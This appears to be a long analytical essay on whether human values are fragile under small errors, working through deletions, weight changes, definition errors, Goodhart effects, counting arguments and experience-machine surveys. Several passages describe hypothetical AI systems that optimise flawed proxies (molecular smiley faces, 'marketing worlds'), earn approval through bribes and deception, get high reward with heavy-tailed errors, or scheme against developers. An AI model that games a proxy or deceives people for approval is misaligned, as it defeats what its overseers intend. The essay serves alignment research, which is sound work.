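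## Errors in what a component means

A specification of human values has to say what each component refers to, and Yudkowsky has claimed that small errors there do serious damage. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone begins to "mutate" a 1,000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value that the resulting AI creates "falls off rapidly". Carlsmith notes that this seems to extend the fragility thesis from a few specific losses, such as the loss of boredom, to "many directions of subtle permutation". The mutation Yudkowsky describes in GreaterWrong's *Complexity of value*, by contrast, is a deletion.

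How quickly value falls depends partly on how the specification is encoded. The smallest possible mutation to a thousand-byte specification flips one of its 8,000 bits. If the bytes are English text, a flip usually produces a typo that readers can still understand. If some of them store a weight in the standard 64-bit format for numbers, 46 of the 64 possible flips change the weight by less than 1 percent, and one reverses its sign. A single flip can garble the rest of a compressed file, but has no effect on a file with an error-correcting code. All these files could describe the same happiness, so counting mutated bytes reveals little about values. Changing the meaning directly, by making "happiness" cover slightly more or slightly less than it should, is more informative.

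### The right weight on the wrong thing

Suppose a value function is a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, in which each f measures how much of one component an outcome contains. Deleting a component sets its w to zero, and a weight change moves its w slightly. A definition error keeps every w the same but replaces one f with a different measure, g. For example, an agent might give "happiness" the correct weight but measure something else under that name.

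Replacing f with g amounts to deleting f and adding g with the same weight. If g has little to do with f, this can be worse than just deleting f, because the agent also spends resources on g. The household agent that took "food" to mean calories wasted $900 on oil and sugar, so it kept 57 percent of the value, less than the 60 percent kept by the agent that ignored food. If g is close enough to f, almost nothing goes wrong. Checking the agent's components and weights against a list would reveal no mistake in either case.

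*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, describes someone who asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building. They define "out" as distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body far from the centre. In ordinary rescues, people who are further from a fire are safer, so the definition works until something searches for any way to increase the distance.

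Learning a definition from examples can go wrong in a similar way. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky criticises Bill Hibbard's proposal that machines learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then treat human happiness as their reward. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that learns "smile" from three photographs of smiles and eight of other things, such as frowns, cats and a boat. Later, as a superintelligence, it comes across a molecular smiley face. A concept of a smile that includes the molecule fits all 11 photographs, and so does one that excludes it.

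He also calculates how many labelled examples an AI would need to identify a concept from examples alone. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. There are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles, and each way is a possible concept. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so identifying a single one would require a label for every possible image. With fewer labels, the AI's choice among the concepts that still fit depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others.

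An agent that wants as many smiles as possible has a reason to make whatever is easiest to produce that counts as a smile. The outcome therefore depends on which borderline cases its definition includes, even if the definition correctly classifies every smile anyone has seen. Hibbard later suggested that expressions of human agreement should reinforce the AI's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers agreeing that hydrogen atoms are happy, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

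Correcting the edges of a concept might not be enough, because the AI could still want the wrong thing. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile would still wire people's faces into permanent smiles once it was powerful enough.

### Whether a capable system would make such a crude mistake

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, replied in the comments that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable concepts. He argued that a superintelligence might fill the world with smiley faces if that was its goal, but it would be able to distinguish smiling faces from happy people.

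Yudkowsky answered that the concepts an AI needs for predicting people are not the ones people would want it to pursue. An AI predicting human approval has reason to learn what causes it, including bribes, deception and flawed arguments. It has no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew all the facts and had a long time to think, because that isn't what determines their reactions. This is a good reply if the AI's goal comes from a concept it formed for prediction. It shows only that predicting people wouldn't require the better concept, not that an AI couldn't learn it.

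About 16 years later, a commenter asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces and reported that it got the answer right. He argued that simple words do carry the meaning Yudkowsky thought they couldn't, and that Yudkowsky had gone wrong by counting possible concepts because he was too pessimistic about inductive biases. Another commenter objected that a model trained to produce answers people rate highly would give the right answer whether or not it cared about smiles. A third pointed out that a model has to learn a good deal about what people like before it can produce such answers.

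The counting argument looks weak in retrospect. We can't infer which concept a system will learn from the number of concepts that fit the examples, and language models clearly learn many that are close to human ones. But as with the most face-like image, a concept that works for ordinary questions about smiles could still give the wrong result when used to search through every possible arrangement of matter.

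### The extremal Goodhart argument

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished several ways this can happen in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In the extremal variant, worlds where the measure is extremely high may differ greatly from the ordinary worlds in which people saw it correlate with their goal.

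Carlsmith calls the literature on this variant the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for the fragility of value. He reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. The true value function and a slightly wrong one are similar enough to be correlated within a restricted range of outcomes.
2. Extreme optimisation searches much harder, and over a much larger range.
3. In the larger range, the correlation breaks down.
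4. Learning that an outcome has the highest possible score on the wrong function therefore reveals nothing about its true value.
5. The best estimate of its true value is the average for the whole range. A random arrangement of matter and energy is boring, so this average is very low.

Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight and that its defenders need to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down, so the third step is unfinished.

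For small weight changes, the third step can be false. In the model with ten multiplied components, an agent with every weight off by 20 percent considers every possible way to divide the budget and still keeps 98 percent of the value. Searching harder can't make the result worse, because the agent has already found the split it prefers. A larger range of outcomes is dangerous when it contains things that score very differently under the right and wrong value functions. Definition errors can easily cause such differences, because new technology can create things, such as molecular smiley faces, that nobody had in mind when they taught the definition. If most slight errors are catastrophic, it must be largely because definitions fail in new situations.

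Carlsmith quotes two passages that make such failures more plausible. In one, Yudkowsky argues that an agent with a false belief makes bad predictions and can learn from them, but that nothing "hits back" if its values fit every test case and go wrong elsewhere. In the other, the writer Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city, then end in opposite parts of the map. The theories all recommend giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor because they have to fit the same familiar cases, but they diverge widely in unfamiliar ones.

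Neither passage shows that a *slightly* wrong definition will fail. Alexander's moral theories start from quite different principles, so it isn't surprising that they end up far apart. Carlsmith instead imagines classical utilitarians splitting into groups with slightly different ideas of optimal pleasure, "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", and asks whether each group would find the other's future worthless. If both kinds involve intense pleasure, it isn't obvious why they would. The first group might value hedonium-2 at 99 percent of hedonium-1, and then a universe full of it would be worth 99 percent as much. The result would be catastrophic only if value dropped steeply somewhere between the two definitions.

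A broken correlation also may not lead to an average outcome. Two value functions could be uncorrelated across almost all possible worlds but rank the same world highest, or they could give almost every world a similar value but rank very different worlds highest, as with the thin spike. The outcome depends on whether the worlds that the wrong function ranks highest are good, and a correlation across all worlds doesn't determine that.

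In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that the top-ranked options may be especially bad. He imagines people searching through possible futures and choosing the one that looks best. The winner will be a "marketing world", a future optimised for looking good. He compares a future where a superintelligence looks after independent, happy people with one where it controls lifelike puppets. The puppets can do whatever most impresses an inspector, so their future is likely to score higher.

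A commenter replied that even if the best-looking world isn't the best one, it isn't necessarily worse than a typical world that passes inspection. If the inspectors' criteria are their best estimate of value, the top-scoring world is still their best choice. Armstrong answered that resources spent on one thing aren't available for another, so the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Another commenter argued that good things often come together. If you ask for a fast and efficient car, you will get an aerodynamic one without mentioning aerodynamics.

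Both sides have a point, because the result depends on what the wrong definition rewards. If the easiest way to get a high score also produces the real thing, as with the car, the agent will produce it. If faking it is easier, the agent will do that, and hard optimisation will move resources away from the real thing. Faking is easier in Armstrong's puppet example, but he doesn't show that most definition errors are like that.

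A more basic objection is that there may be no single correct definition to compare with. According to *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, the usual presentation of Goodhart's law assumes that people have a specific set of true values, and this assumption fails when you try to model people in detail and infer their values. If so, some small differences in definition may not be errors, because nothing makes one definition of "happiness" more correct than a very similar one. Large differences, such as counting molecular smiley faces as happiness, would still be unacceptable.

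### Rare errors and hard searches

If an agent's score for every outcome is within ε of the true value, the agent loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. If its errors are small only in ordinary cases, the loss depends on how often large errors occur among the outcomes it can reach. With *light-tailed* errors, such as those on a bell curve, the chance of an error falls extremely quickly as its size grows. With *heavy-tailed* errors, the chance falls much more slowly, so an agent that considers enough options will find some with enormous errors.

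Suppose the true values of an agent's options follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One agent has light-tailed errors, misjudging every option by amounts that follow a bell curve of the same width. The other has heavy-tailed errors. It scores 999 options in 1,000 perfectly and overrates the rest by at least 1, and the chance that it overrates one of these by more than t is 1/t³. Both agents' errors are unrelated to the true values. The table shows the average true value of options that reach a given score.

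| Score of at least | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

About half of a very high score usually comes from the option's true value when errors are light-tailed, but nearly all of it usually comes from one huge error when they are heavy-tailed. With 1,000 options, the agent with heavy-tailed errors usually makes the better choice, because it judges almost every option correctly. With a billion options, the best has a true value of about 6. The agent with light-tailed errors picks one with a true value of about 4 on average, while the other agent picks one that scores around 100 but is usually no better than a random option.

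Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They studied a common way of training language models, in which developers reward a model for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the errors in the reward are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while doing no more good than the original, even with the penalty in place.

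A definition error can behave like the heavy-tailed case. A concept of a smile might correctly classify almost everything ever photographed but give an enormous score to a galaxy full of molecular faces. The mistake does no harm while the agent can only choose among ordinary situations.

In his essay, Armstrong therefore favours limited searches. In the comments, he supposes that one possible world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a trap that looks even better. A search through 10¹⁰² random worlds would find about 100 acceptable ones and almost certainly no traps. But a search through 10¹²¹ would find about ten traps, and one of them would rank highest. When a commenter suggests taking the first world that passes inspection, Armstrong agrees that this would be better still.

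### A threshold in the wrong place

A tiny error in a definition can also destroy all of an outcome's value. Suppose an outcome is worth nothing unless one component gets at least a tenth of the resources. Above that threshold, the outcome's value equals the share left for everything else. Food might be like this if people needed a certain amount to survive and had no use for more.

The best plan gives the component exactly 0.1 of the resources and has a value of 0.9. An agent that puts the threshold at 0.099 provides 0.099, and the result is worth zero. An agent that puts it at 0.101 gets 0.899, nearly the maximum. If errors in the two directions are equally likely, half of them lose all the value, however small the errors are. The agent has every component and gives each the right weight, but it is wrong about what counts as enough.

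The agent with the threshold of 0.099 misjudges only the splits between 0.099 and 0.1, or one in every 1,000. If its developers tested it on 1,000 random splits, they would have a 37 percent chance of missing the mistake. But the agent chooses a split it misjudges every time, because it wants to spend only as much on the component as it considers enough.

Such a tiny error is disastrous only because value drops to zero all at once. Suppose instead that value falls to zero gradually as the component's share drops from 0.1 to 0.09, and that the agent places this whole range 0.001 too low. The agent then loses about 10 percent of the value, or about 1 percent if the error is 0.0001. Errors are safe if they are small compared with the width of the range.

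An agent that knows it might be wrong can also leave a margin. If it thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.095 and 0.105, its best plan is to provide 0.105. When the true threshold is 0.1, this gives a value of 0.895 out of a possible 0.9. But this protection works only if the agent knows that there is a threshold and which side of it is safe. An AI that has never doubted that molecular smiley faces are smiles would see no reason to leave a margin.

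## What share of possible changes is catastrophic

The claim that most small changes to human values are catastrophic is about a proportion, so it depends on which changes are included and how they are counted. Unless both are specified, the proportion could be anything from none to all for the same value function. For example, half of all errors about a threshold can be catastrophic, while small errors in the weights rarely are.

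### One value function, opposite answers

In the model with ten essential components, an agent's spending on each component equals the weight it gives that component, and the share of value it retains is exp(−Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ)). We count a change as catastrophic if the agent retains less than half of the value. The table shows the results for different ways of drawing changes at random, with the typical share given as a geometric mean.

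| How we draw the change | Catastrophic changes | Typical retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one component | 100% | 0% |
| Multiply each weight by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Redraw all ten weights from scratch | 22% | 59% |

No pattern of errors in the second row is catastrophic. The worst patterns push every weight to one limit or the other. If *m* of the ten weights rise by half and the rest fall by half, the retained share is 3^(m/10) / (1 + m/5), which reaches its minimum of 86 percent when *m* is 4.

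In the third row, the agent knows nothing about the right weights except that they add up to 1. The weights are drawn as the lengths of the ten pieces of a stick broken at nine random points. The average of ln vᵢ is then −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about −2.83. Since ln 0.1 is about −2.30, the typical retained share is exp(2.30 − 2.83), or 59 percent. Fewer than one draw in 5,000 leaves less than a tenth of the value.

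These redrawn weights never include a deletion. When probability is spread smoothly over a range of weights, the chance of landing in an interval shrinks with its width, and a single point such as zero has no width, so the chance of landing exactly on it is zero. There is a 0.9 percent chance that at least one of the ten weights falls below a thousandth of its proper size, but a thousandfold cut to one weight still leaves 55 percent of the value if the others are right.

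We get deletions only if we add them separately. We might assume that a component is deleted with probability *p* and that otherwise the weights change only slightly. The catastrophic share is then *p*. That number describes how errors arise, and we can't work it out by studying human values.

These percentages also depend on the scale. If true value is the product without the exponents, changing the weights by up to half typically leaves 66 percent of the value, but can leave as little as 23 percent. Redrawing the weights typically leaves 0.5 percent.

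### How complexity could make value fragile

MIRI lists the fragility of value and the complexity of value as separate theses. The complexity thesis is that even an idealised version of human preferences would take a long computer program to describe. Whether this complexity makes human values easy to break depends on how many of their components are essential.

If *k* of a value function's *n* components are essential, deleting one component at random is catastrophic with probability *k*/*n*. *In Praise of Boredom* names three qualities whose individual loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. If these were the only essential components out of 100, 3 percent of deletions would be catastrophic. Adding 900 dispensable components would reduce this to 0.3 percent, so by this measure, greater complexity makes value less fragile.

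But a longer list also gives developers more chances to leave something out. Suppose each component goes missing independently with probability *q*. All the essential ones survive with probability (1 − q)^k, so

chance of losing at least one essential component = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If *q* is 5 percent, the chance of missing at least one essential component is 14 percent with three essential components and 79 percent with 30. The total number of components doesn't affect this chance. An agent whose values should have 1,000 components, three of them essential, would lack about 50 on average but still have an 86 percent chance of keeping all three essential ones. If its values should have only 30 components, all essential, the chance of keeping them all would be 21 percent.

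An argument from complexity to fragility therefore needs several premises:

- Human values take a long time to describe because they have many separate components, rather than a few intricate ones.
- A large number of those components are essential.
- The components go missing more or less independently.
- The chance of missing each one doesn't fall much as the list gets longer.

The risk depends mainly on *k*, the number of essential components. If *k* stays small, a longer list adds no danger. The risk also depends on whether essential components go missing independently. If a training method either captures all of them or misses them all, and misses them 5 percent of the time, the risk is 5 percent whether there are three or 30. If they go missing independently, keeping the total risk at 5 percent requires a *q* of 1.7 percent for three essential components and 0.17 percent for 30.

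The number of components has less effect on how much value is lost when weights change. If the exponents in the product add up to 1, changing every weight by up to half leaves at least 86 percent of the value, however many components there are. Redrawing the weights from scratch typically leaves 56 percent of the value with a thousand components, hardly less than with ten.

Forethought models the value of a future as a different product to explain how one flaw could spoil an otherwise great future. The product has N factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and each factor gets an independent random score between 0 and 1. Six scores that average 0.78 can multiply to 0.02 if one of them is 0.03. The average future is worth 2^−N of the maximum, which is about 3 percent for five factors, and each extra factor halves it.

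In that model every factor counts at full strength. If we give each factor an exponent of 1/N, the average future is worth 40 percent with five factors and stays above 36 percent however many we add. So extra factors make the future much worse on average only if each one adds to the total exponent, rather than taking a share of a fixed total. Forethought also counts futures rather than changes to a value function. An agent with slightly wrong weights wouldn't give each factor a random score, because it would still be trying to raise all of them.

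### Definition errors near a cliff

The share of definition errors that are fatal depends on how close the agent's plan is to a point where value collapses. In the earlier threshold example, the best plan was right at the threshold. Suppose instead that the agent leaves a margin, and that its errors about the threshold's position follow a bell curve. The table gives the chance that the plan still crosses the true threshold, with the margin measured in standard deviations of the error.

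| Margin | One threshold | Ten independent thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 82% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% |

If the margin for error is fixed, halving the errors can remove nearly all the danger. Having more cliffs makes a value function more dangerous, for the same reason that having more essential components does.

Cross and colleagues prove that when no state is perfect, a test that permits even one wrong score can let a catastrophic value function through. In their railway example, people score the four settings of two switches at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. Suppose we pick one setting at random and replace its score with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent causes a crash only if we pick the crash setting and give it a score above 0.9. The chance of that is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5 percent.

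The result changes with 20 switches, which have more than a million settings. Suppose that no setting truly scores above 0.9 and that we replace one score in every 1,000. About 100 of the new scores will exceed 0.9, so the agent will almost certainly choose a setting with one of those scores. Because we replaced scores regardless of what the settings were worth, the agent has in effect chosen a setting at random. If most settings are terrible, most of these changes are catastrophic, even though 99.9 percent of the agent's scores are still correct.

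This is a good argument for fragility if errors are scattered this way. Weight changes don't scatter errors, because an agent that slightly undervalues novelty misjudges similar futures by similar amounts. Definition errors are often somewhere in between, because an agent with a wrong definition misjudges a whole class of unfamiliar things.

Having many excellent options also makes a catastrophic change less likely. Suppose scores can't go above 1 and a tenth of all states deserve a 1. Cross and colleagues would call an agent's values catastrophic only if it underrated every one of those states and overrated a terrible one, which means being wrong about more than a tenth of all states.

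### The same values in different files

The share also depends on how we write the values down. Here are some ways to store the ten equal weights in a file:

- **Switches.** One bit per component says whether it counts. Flipping any bit deletes a component, so 100 percent of single edits are catastrophic.
- **Standard 64-bit numbers.** Eight of the 64 possible flips to each weight are catastrophic, or 12.5 percent. Apart from the sign flip, each of these changes the weight's size at least 65,000-fold.
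- **Tally marks.** Each component gets ten marks. Adding or erasing one mark changes a weight by 10 percent, so no single edit is catastrophic.

Yudkowsky's claim, quoted by Carlsmith, that value "falls off rapidly" under mutation would be true if each entry in a file encoding human values switched a whole component on or off, but not if each entry only added a little to a component's weight.

A change can also be larger than its notation suggests. Forethought considers future generations who discount each successive year by 2 percent when they shouldn't. Only one number changes, from 0 to 0.02, but for most of the future this is close to a deletion. The weight on the thousandth year falls about 600-million-fold, and a million equally good years count for only as much as 50 would without discounting.

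### What the main claims need

The table compares the main claims about fragility by the kind of change each one needs and the share of catastrophic outcomes it implies.

| Claim | Kind of change | Share implied | Does the illustration support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Value is Fragile*: more than one "single blow" would destroy all value | Deletion | At least two deletions | Yes, if the agent can get everything else it wants without the missing component |
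| *Value is Fragile*: a future without detailed inheritance of human values is nearly worthless | Any loss of detail | Nearly all | For paperclip maximisers, but not for slight losses |
| MIRI: 90 percent right doesn't mean 90 percent of the value | Any 10 percent error | None stated | Yes, but every digit of a phone number is essential |
| MIRI: a random utility function would produce nothing worthwhile | A completely new value function | Nearly all | Yes, but it isn't about near misses |
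| Yudkowsky's mutation claim, quoted by Carlsmith | Random edits | Most | No, the example he gives elsewhere is a deletion |
| Extremal Goodhart, as Carlsmith reconstructs it | Mainly definition errors | Most | Only if the correlation breaks down and the top-ranked outcomes are bad |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: omitted attributes sink to their floors | Deletion | All omissions, under their conditions | Yes, but the harm depends on the floors |
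| Cross and colleagues: a catastrophic value function can pass a strict test | Any change the test allows | At least one | Yes |
| *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*: slightly rewarding a means can ruin the result | An added component | At least one | Yes, in an environment where the real goal pays off rarely |
| Forethought: one flaw can lose most of the value | An outcome that does badly on one factor | Most futures | Yes, if value is a plain product |

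The best-supported claims are about deletions, completely new value functions, or the existence of at least one bad case. None of them shows that most small changes are catastrophic. The extremal Goodhart argument comes closest, but it doesn't establish which errors are likely.

### Choosing a measure

One principled way to assign probabilities to value functions is by *description length*, the length of the shortest program that computes each one. Every extra bit halves a function's probability. This measure makes some deletions very likely. If a taste for novelty takes 100 bits to describe, then before training, the version of human values without it is 2^100 times as probable as the full version. Training would have to provide 100 bits of evidence to make the two equally probable. Examples of bored people could easily provide that much, but there might be no such evidence for a feature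 that never varies in the training data.

But the length of a description depends on the language. In a language with a single short word for human boredom, the full version would have a short description. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, points out that an efficient language gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses. "Simple" then just means "likely", so an intuition about which values are simple isn't independent evidence of which are likely.

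Counting random edits makes sense if the edits really are random, as when a fault corrupts a file. Training doesn't work like that, because it tends to remove errors that hurt a network's score.

Predicting what AI will do requires knowing how often realistic training produces each error. For a developer, dataset and training run drawn from those likely to occur, the question is how often the resulting values would retain less than half of what is valuable. This has a definite answer, but finding it requires evidence about training as well as a theory of value.

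Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* takes a similar approach to futures. It calls a moral view "fussy" if mostly great futures, by that view's standards, are very unlikely, with a probability of perhaps less than 1 percent. This probability comes from a reasonable forecast that assumes humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. Under a different assumption, the probability may be very different, even though the moral view is just as fussy.

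Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes this point with aeroplanes. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them. Similarly, very few possible genomes produce wings, but wings have evolved more than once through natural selection. The philosopher William MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. After considering arguments about whether people might aim for the best futures, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent, though he still thinks the target is narrow.

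### Whether counting possibilities shows anything

A more radical objection is that a count of possibilities is meaningless until someone specifies the process that picks among them. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a circle and an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The chance that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. If you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the chance is 1/3. If you pick a random radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If you pick the chord's midpoint at random within the circle, it is 1/4. Each method treats its own possibilities equally, and "a random chord" doesn't specify which method to use.

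Belrose and Pope reply to the argument that AIs will probably scheme against their developers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They observe that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit all 992 has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of those functions get even half of the other sums right. Yet trained networks do generalise to new sums, so training must favour some of those functions much more than others.

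They also describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. Many of these networks had parameters close to those of a normally trained network, but scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing would score 50 percent. The normal network scored 98.5 percent. A good network can therefore have many bad networks close to it without ordinary training ending up at one of them. This is evidence about how networks classify data, though, not about what a hard search would find.

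The best reply comes from a commenter on the post about Bertrand's paradox, who argued that we may not know the right set of possibilities, but friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any set we could choose unless we build a lot of specific information into it. The commenter compared this to a growing mole, which is a reason to worry about cancer even though a doctor still needs to check it. Counting gives a starting probability, and the final estimate then depends almost entirely on the details of training. The commenter illustrated this with invented numbers, starting with a chance of one in 10^9999 that a random superintelligent network would be friendly and ending at perhaps 50 percent after accounting for training.

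The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and answered with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common, because evolution favours legs. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, but thought it should be given less weight the further the counting method is from how developers train AI.

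The commenter's reply works fairly well for completely random goals, because many different measures give the same answer. It doesn't work for small changes. In the ten-component model, 100 percent of small changes are catastrophic if each change deletes a component, and none are if each change slightly adjusts the weights. Neither choice requires special information about what people want. Counting can therefore justify some initial suspicion of an AI whose goals could be anything, but it can't show that an AI whose values are nearly right will probably ruin the future.

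## Whether human values have essential components

The danger of deletions depends on how many components of human value are essential, which we can't calculate without making judgements about particular futures. For a given component, we can imagine a future that has everything else people care about and ask whether it would be any better than an empty universe. People can want to keep a component that isn't essential, just as many people want a garden but don't think a house without one is worthless.

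Gambles can make the test more precise. Suppose you would choose the incomplete future for certain over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. By your standards, the incomplete future then has more than 10 percent of the best future's value. If the component is essential, you should prefer the gamble however small the chance of getting the best future.

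The obvious components to test are the three in Yudkowsky's thought experiments: consciousness, contact with reality and novelty.

### Consciousness

Consciousness is arguably essential because nothing can be good for anyone if nobody experiences anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, *mental state theories* of well-being hold that what doesn't affect our consciousness cannot be good or bad for us. The best known is *hedonism*, which holds that only pleasure and pain matter for well-being. Under these theories, a universe of unconscious machines contains no well-being, whatever the machines discover. Many people who reject hedonism could agree, because friendship and the appreciation of beauty also seem to need somebody who feels something. Consciousness would then multiply the value of other goods rather than add to it, so those goods would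 have no value without it.

The opposing case relies on theories on which value doesn't depend on consciousness. If well-being means getting what you want, and an unconscious agent can want things, then its getting them might have some value. Knowledge might have some value even if nobody enjoys having it. Forethought mentions environmentalist views on which the best outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature reserve, much of which would presumably be lifeless. Carlsmith also knows people with sympathies for illusionism, roughly the view that consciousness as usually conceived is an illusion. These people are much less inclined than Yudkowsky to tie moral importance to consciousness, though Carlsmith calls this a fringe position.

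Each of these replies depends on a premise that many people would reject, for example that an unconscious machine's wants matter. Consciousness is therefore the most convincing of the three candidates.

### Contact with reality

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could make you feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank without knowing it. He thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to have access to a reality deeper than anything people can build.

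Nozick's second reason for not plugging into the experience machine comes closest to making reality essential. He argued that there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave, kind or witty, and he called plugging in "a kind of suicide". If that were literally true, no one in a civilisation of people in tanks would be living a life. The comparison with death seems too strong, because a person in the tank is still having wonderful experiences.

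In his 1989 version, Nozick asks a milder question, whether life in the machine would be the best life or tie for best. He describes a man whose family and friends only pretend to love and admire him, and who never finds out. Few parents would wish such a life on their children. But if contact with reality were essential, a child who had lived that life might as well never have been born, and few parents would accept that conclusion. Nozick also thinks a machine that gave everyone the same illusion might be less objectionable, which suggests that contact with reality comes in degrees.

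Surveys have since tested Nozick's prediction. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave first-year students several versions of the story. In one, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences, and must choose where to spend the rest. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland changed the story so that both lives would be equally pleasant. Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question, telling people they were already in a machine and could leave.

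| Choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Stay in ordinary life or enter Nozick's machine | 84% |
| Boris: real life or a much more enjoyable machine life | 45% |
| Boris: real life or an equally enjoyable machine life | 90% |
| Leave the machine to be a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Leave the machine for a maximum security prison | 13% |

In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, 77 percent of 1,642 philosophers also said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13 percent said they would.

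The reasons people give make the refusals harder to interpret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who turned down Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey ignored a premise of the story, for example by worrying about a malfunction. Others cited duties to their families, although Nozick had said that everybody could plug in. De Brigard attributes such refusals to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as an explanation and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

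Rowland suggests instead that many people value both reality and pleasure but give pleasure more weight. That would explain why half of De Brigard's participants would leave for Monaco and hardly any for prison. It also fits the two versions of Boris's choice, because when both lives are equally pleasant, even a slight preference for reality is enough to determine the choice. The 90 percent figure therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

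If a life without contact with reality were worth nothing, any real life worth living would be better, including a bearable one in prison. Most of De Brigard's participants chose the experience machine over prison, but this is weak evidence against that view because only 24 people answered the question and some may have thought prison worse than death. In Rowland's story, Boris will die unless he picks one of the two lives. The survey didn't let people answer that he should die rather than enter the machine, which would have directly tested whether reality is essential.

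The surveys also concern one person's life. More would be lost if everybody were in a machine, because nobody would do science or write books outside the machines. Even so, the evidence suggests that for most people, reality is valuable but enough pleasure can at least partly replace it.

### Novelty

Repeating an experience may add no value, just as a second copy of a novel adds nothing to the story. If so, a future of identical lives, each perfected for well-being, could lose almost all its value, and Forethought lists this among possible moral catastrophes. But even on this view, the first occurrence is good, so a universe that repeats one wonderful day is worth slightly more than nothing.

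One argument that repetition does little harm is that the millionth replay of an experience feels as good as the first to whoever is having it, so a hedonist should see no loss. A reader commenting on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to "collapse … into orgasmium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The reader's only condition was that people first meet their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

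The economist Robin Hanson asked in a comment whether Yudkowsky was describing only his own concept of boredom. Hanson suggested that successful people who buy a new car every year want the status that novelty signals and don't expect to learn anything. Another reader replied that such people's lives still change from year to year, and that they would find the repetitiveness of a video game unbearable. Hanson's examples are good evidence that many people need less novelty than Yudkowsky does. That is a difference in weight, whereas the reader who would accept orgasmium seems to give novelty no weight.

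A further comment pointed out that interest in repeated pleasures recovers with time, as it does for someone who eats strawberries every six months. If it recovered completely in that time, a rotation of about 180 favourite days could fill an endless life without becoming boring. People may therefore need only limited variety to avoid boredom, though a mind that never got bored would have no reason to rotate its days.

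### The product of many factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even a future most people would love could lose most of its potential value because of one flaw. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little suffering and no war. It could still be far too small, mistreat digital minds, or rest on a mistaken view of well-being. For example, "happiness machines" in constant bliss might be nearly worthless if achievement and friendship matter. But if only experience matters, a civilisation full of achievement and friendship would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

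Forethought's model multiplies independent random scores for each factor. With five factors, three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034 of the maximum. Forethought takes the 99.9th percentile, 0.48, as the best feasible future here. These figures are correct, but elsewhere the essay defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64 in this model. By that definition, a typical future has 1.5 percent of the best feasible value, and only about one in 160 is "mostly great".

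When each factor is raised to the power of 1/5, a typical future has 43 percent of the best feasible value, and 35 percent of futures are mostly great. So multiplying the factors together doesn't by itself make great futures rare.
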